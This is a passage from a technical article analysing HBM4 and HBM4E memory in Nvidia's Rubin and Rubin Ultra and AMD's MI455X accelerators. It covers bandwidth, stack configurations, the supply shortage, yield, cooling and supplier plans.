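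The seven-stack count is an inference, and eight stacks of 32 GB at the standard 8 Gb/s would fit almost as well, giving 2.05 TB and 131 TB/s. But the standard allows a 32 GB stack only with eight 32 Gb dies, while the rack's 36 GB stacks use 24 Gb dies, so Nvidia would need a different memory part for a lower-volume product. With seven stacks it could use the same part, and it might also be able to sell GPUs on which one stack or its PHY had failed.

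### AMD's twelve stacks

AMD's MI455X, the MI400 model that competes most directly with Rubin, has 432 GB of HBM4 and 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth. After Nvidia's cut, AMD's published bandwidth is 2% higher than Rubin's. AMD planned to start shipping the MI455X in the second half of 2026.

Nvidia and AMD reach nearly the same bandwidth in different ways. According to Zuhair, AMD uses 12-high stacks, and Nvidia has to raise its pin speed to compete because its eight-stack interface is narrower. At 36 GB per stack, AMD's 432 GB requires twelve stacks, which deliver 19.66 TB/s at 6.4 Gb/s per pin. This agrees with AMD's figure.

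| Accelerator | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Stacks | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Time to read all memory (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin in the NVL72 | 288 | 19.2 | 8 | 9.4 | 15 |
| Rubin in the HGX NVL8 | about 250 | about 16 | probably 7 | about 9 | about 15 |
| MI455X | 432 | 19.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 22 |

AMD's pins run below the standard's 8 Gb/s, so AMD should be able to use stacks that are too slow for Nvidia. Its accelerator holds 50% more data, which leaves more room for long conversations or many users, but AMD has to buy four more stacks per accelerator and find shoreline and interposer space for them. A model that fits in either accelerator does not run noticeably faster on AMD's, because the bandwidth is almost the same.

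AMD's Helios rack also holds 72 accelerators, so it has about 31 TB of HBM4, compared with 20.7 TB in Nvidia's rack. The two racks have almost the same total bandwidth.

### 576,000 stacks a month

In July 2026, Nvidia said Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. The company expected $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in its third quarter, about a fifth of its data centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. On 1 December, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice-president for large-scale computing, said shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month, the fastest ramp in the company's history.

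박 works out what this means for memory:

1,000 racks × 72 GPUs × 8 stacks = 576,000 stacks per month

If every rack is an NVL72, Nvidia's racks need 6.9 million DRAM dies and 576,000 base dies a month, at twelve DRAM dies and one base die per stack. Some stacks fail in assembly, so the makers have to build about 650,000 stacks a month if 99% of joints succeed. These figures exclude the HGX boards and AMD's accelerators.

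An AI data centre that Nvidia is building with Noetra, a Japanese company, will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs and need 220,000 stacks, less than twelve days' worth at the December rate. By Nvidia's estimate, a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so a month's racks would fill about 180 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

### Export rules and Chinese makers

US export rules cover HBM4. A rule issued by the Commerce Department in December 2024 requires a licence to export HBM to China if the memory delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. An HBM4 stack running at the standard's top rate would need an area of more than 1,000 square millimetres to stay below that limit, and real stacks are several times smaller. HBM already mounted beside a processor falls under the separate rules on accelerators.

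Chinese makers were about two generations behind when the first HBM4 samples reached customers. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was reportedly sampling HBM3 in late 2025 and aiming for mass production in 2026. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it had developed its own HBM for its Ascend 950 accelerators. The faster version of this memory was planned for the end of 2026 and would give each accelerator 144 GB, half of Rubin's capacity, and 4 TB/s, about a fifth of Rubin's bandwidth.

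## What is planned for HBM4E, and how may shortages change it?

All three memory makers plan to supply HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, for 2027 accelerators. Nvidia has shown one of these, Rubin Ultra, with a terabyte of HBM4E. Since August 2026, press reports have described test versions that have a quarter of that or less because Nvidia may not be able to buy enough memory.

### Faster pins, same width

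HBM4E keeps HBM4's 2,048-bit interface and 32 channels, according to Tom's Hardware, so its extra bandwidth must come from faster pins. In late 2025, TSMC and GUC described pin speeds of 12 to 12.8 Gb/s by 2027, which would give 3.1 to 3.3 TB/s per stack. GUC puts the power of the processor's PHY at 9 watts per stack, up from 6 for HBM3E. Because the PHY carries 2.5 times as much data, the energy per bit falls from about 0.63 to 0.38 picojoules. Even so, the PHYs for sixteen stacks would use 144 watts.

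The first samples were faster than that plan. Samsung (2026) began shipping them on 29 May 2026, with a "stable" pin speed of 14 Gb/s that can rise to 16 Gb/s. SK hynix followed on 18 June with samples running at up to 16 Gb/s, according to its press release, which DIGITIMES carried as *SK hynix Ships Samples of 12-Layer Next-Gen 'HBM4E'*. At 16 Gb/s, 2,048 wires carry roughly 4 TB/s per stack, which matches the figure in HotHardware's *SK Hynix Fires Back In The AI Memory Race*.

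| Maker | First samples | Stack | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | May 2026 | 12-high, 48 GB | 14, up to 16 | 3.6, up to 4.1 | To follow customers' schedules |
| SK hynix | June 2026 | 12-high, 48 GB | up to 16 | up to 4.1 | No date given |
| Micron | None announced by mid-June 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | 2027 |

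SK hynix and Samsung both reach 48 GB in a twelve-die HBM4E stack by using 32 Gb dies instead of the 24 Gb dies in a 36 GB HBM4 stack. SK hynix also moved to a newer DRAM process, 1c, according to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *SK hynix Ships 12-High HBM4E Samples, Boosts Bandwidth to 16Gbps* (2026). Samsung already used 1c in HBM4. Micron is developing its HBM4E on 1-gamma, its name for roughly the same generation, Converge Digest reports. In June, the industry expected Micron's samples in the second half of 2026 at the latest, according to 第一财经's *HBM4E竞速开启，SK海力士与三星电子抢跑* (2026).

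Accelerators will probably run HBM4E stacks more slowly than the samples. Samsung advertised HBM4 at 11.7 Gb/s, but Nvidia settled on 9.4 Gb/s for Rubin, about 80% of that speed. If HBM4E's speed is reduced by the same proportion, 16 Gb/s becomes 12.9 Gb/s, almost exactly the speed TSMC and GUC had described.

The samples also still had to pass qualification. An industry official quoted in *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026) stressed that neither Korean company had claimed to have passed it or begun volume production. It is unclear whether JEDEC has finished a separate HBM4E standard, and neither company's announcement cites one.

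### Rubin Ultra's terabyte

In early 2026, Nvidia demonstrated Rubin Ultra, a package due in 2027 with four compute chiplets (separate dies that work as one processor) and 1 TB of HBM4E. A new rack called Kyber will hold 144 of these packages, according to Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*.

Nvidia announced sixteen stacks per package, so each must hold 64 GB for the package to reach 1 TB. That takes sixteen 32 Gb dies per stack. Sixteen of the 12-high stacks that Samsung and SK hynix have sampled would provide only 768 GB. Samsung plans a 16-high, 64 GB version, but Micron expects such stacks to become common some time after late 2027.

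Korean press coverage nevertheless gives 12-high HBM4E as Nvidia's original plan. For instance, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports this and repeats the 1 TB figure, but sixteen 12-high stacks would hold only 768 GB. Either Nvidia had already dropped to 768 GB before the shortage reports began, or the reported original stack height is wrong.

### The smaller versions

In early August 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia had tested at least three Rubin Ultra samples with different amounts of memory. Some had 192 or 256 GB, which is less than Rubin's 288 GB. Some used HBM4 instead of HBM4E, and some had fewer than sixteen stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. 권 adds that Nvidia was testing 8-high stacks.

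In September, Wang's *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (2026) described Nvidia as moving toward 8-high stacks. The German IT firm ctsd, in *Nvidia Rubin Ultra* (2026), relayed another report that Nvidia is replacing standard HBM4E with its own NVHBM.

The reports don't say how many stacks the 192 and 256 GB versions have, but eight 8-high stacks would produce both figures:

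| Stack | Capacity per stack (GB) | Eight stacks (GB) | Sixteen stacks (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-high, 24 Gb dies | 24 | 192 | 384 |
| 8-high, 32 Gb dies | 32 | 256 | 512 |
| 12-high, 24 Gb dies | 36 | 288 | 576 |
| 12-high, 32 Gb dies | 48 | 384 | 768 |
| 16-high, 32 Gb dies | 64 | 512 | 1,024 |

Removing layers reduces capacity but doesn't narrow the interface, because every stack has 2,048 data wires regardless of how many dies it contains. Removing stacks reduces both. Even with only 192 GB, eight HBM4E stacks at 14 Gb/s would deliver 28.7 TB/s, about 50% more than Rubin. Eight HBM4 stacks at Rubin's pin speed would only match Rubin's 19.2 TB/s, shared among four compute chiplets instead of two. For a customer whose model fits in 192 GB, the choice between HBM4 and HBM4E therefore matters more than the number of layers.

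A larger model, with a trillion weights at four bits each, takes up 500 GB. It would fit in one 1 TB accelerator with room for the KV cache. Two 256 GB accelerators could hold the weights but would have only 12 GB left over, so in practice the model would need three. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, likewise expects cloud providers to reconsider how many GPUs large models require. The extra accelerators would also add bandwidth and computing power, but the customer has to pay for them.

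Nvidia has not confirmed any of the smaller versions and has publicly shown only the 1 TB configuration. It told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact", but it was responding to an earlier SemiAnalysis report that the Kyber rack had slipped to 2028, and it did not address the memory. SemiAnalysis had also raised the possibility of a memory downgrade before The Information's article. According to 권, Nvidia had not fixed the final specification or the price as of August, and it could still adjust the design before launch in the second half of 2027. The samples may be a precaution, since testing a version is much cheaper than committing to it.

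### Why memory is short

HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio rises with each generation, according to Micron figures reported by S&P Global. TrendForce expects HBM's share of the three makers' DRAM wafers to grow from 18% at the end of 2025 to 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. At a ratio of three to one, that 30% of the wafers would yield about an eighth of the bits. Unless the makers add wafers, each additional gigabyte of HBM means at least three gigabytes less memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

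This also drives up the price. For a wafer of HBM to bring in as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, each gigabyte has to sell for more than three times as much, before counting the base die and the cost of stacking. Ordinary DRAM has also become very expensive. Rising memory prices lifted Micron's gross margin to 87% in the quarter that ended in August 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). 박 (2026) reports in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* that Micron has contracted most of its 2027 HBM supply at sharply higher prices and expects the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow.

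Using less memory per accelerator would let the same supply of DRAM dies equip more racks. The 1 TB version of Rubin Ultra needs 256 DRAM dies, and a 256 GB version needs 64 of the same density. The dies for one Kyber rack at full capacity could therefore fill four racks of the 256 GB version.

Micron's executives say meaningful new supply may not arrive until 2028 (Liang, 2026, *Micron*). Their forecasts deserve some caution, because Micron is negotiating long-term contracts and benefits if customers expect the shortage to last. But TrendForce, which does not sell memory, also expects the shortage to continue through 2027, and thinks it makes lower-capacity HBM more likely across the industry.

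### Yield and heat in tall stacks

권 also mentions doubts about the yield (the share of stacks that work) of 12-high HBM4E. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung's "reliability yield" exceeded 70% in internal tests. If 70% of 12-high stacks worked and bad joints caused all the failures, each joint would succeed about 97% of the time. At that rate, about 79% of 8-high stacks would work, but only 62% of 16-high ones.

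By the same estimate, moving from 12-high to 8-high stacks would save about 11% of the dies needed for a given amount of working memory. That is useful, but much less than Nvidia would save by putting less memory in each accelerator. Yield better explains why Nvidia would avoid 16-high stacks than why it would drop to 8-high.

Taller stacks are also harder to cool. Heat from the base die has to pass through every DRAM die to reach the cooler on top. Hot DRAM loses its charge faster, so it must be refreshed more often. SK hynix says its HBM4E has 17% better heat resistance than its HBM4, and Samsung claims an improvement of more than 14% in thermal resistance (the temperature rise per watt).

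Samsung's figures allow a rough check on whether this is enough. At 14 Gb/s, its HBM4E moves 20% more data than its HBM4 did at 11.7 Gb/s. If power grows in proportion to the data rate, the 16% gain in energy efficiency cancels most of the increase, and the stack uses about 3% more power. With the lower thermal resistance, it would warm up about a tenth less than HBM4. At 16 Gb/s that advantage is gone, and a 16-high stack would have four more dies for heat to pass through than a 12-high one.

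### Hybrid bonding

Tiny solder bumps connect the dies in today's stacks. SK hynix melts the bumps to form the joints, then fills the gaps between the dies with a liquid that hardens, a process it calls MR-MUF. The filling holds the stack together and helps carry heat away.

Hybrid bonding joins dies without solder bumps. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them, so that the copper pads on one die fuse with those on the other. With no gap between the dies, heat passes through more easily and more dies fit into the same height. But a speck of dust can hold the surfaces apart and ruin the bond, so the process needs much cleaner conditions and more precise equipment than soldering.

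Memory makers have delayed the move to hybrid bonding. In July 2026, Han (2026) reported in *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* that cooling would decide the competition in high-capacity HBM. JEDEC's higher limit on stack height probably explains part of the delay, because it leaves about 46 micrometres for each die and its joint in a 16-high stack, which is enough for solder bumps. An 8-high stack has about 86 micrometres per layer, so if Nvidia does choose stacks with fewer dies, memory makers will have even less reason to adopt hybrid bonding soon.

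### What the suppliers are doing

Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to a ZDNet Korea report cited by Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*. Those shipments would be in time for an accelerator launching in the second half of that year, and the plan makes an HBM4 version of Rubin Ultra more plausible.

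Some 8-high stacks may go into the current generation. In August, Nvidia reportedly asked both companies to raise the share of 8-high HBM4 in their deliveries for Vera Rubin (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). The request implies that some deliveries were already 8-high, which is hard to reconcile with volume shipments starting only in 2027, unless the early quantities were small. If some of the 8-high stacks use 32 Gb dies, the HGX Rubin NVL8 could have eight of them per GPU instead of seven 12-high stacks.

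More capacity will take longer. Micron said in 2025 that its HBM plant in Singapore would contribute to supply from 2027, but the plant assembles and tests stacks and does not make the scarce DRAM wafers. SK hynix plans to double its memory production capacity within five years, or about 15% a year. TrendForce forecasts that HBM's share of wafers will grow by more than a third in 2027 alone, so much of the near-term increase in HBM output would have to come from wafers now used for ordinary DRAM.

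In summer 2026, Nvidia also signed a strategic agreement with SK Group, the parent of Nvidia's largest supplier, SK hynix. The agreement is worth $500 billion according to 권, but that sum covers the whole group and is not the size of a memory order. Under the agreement, Nvidia and SK hynix will jointly develop HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations, which would let Nvidia wait longer before deciding how much memory Rubin Ultra gets.
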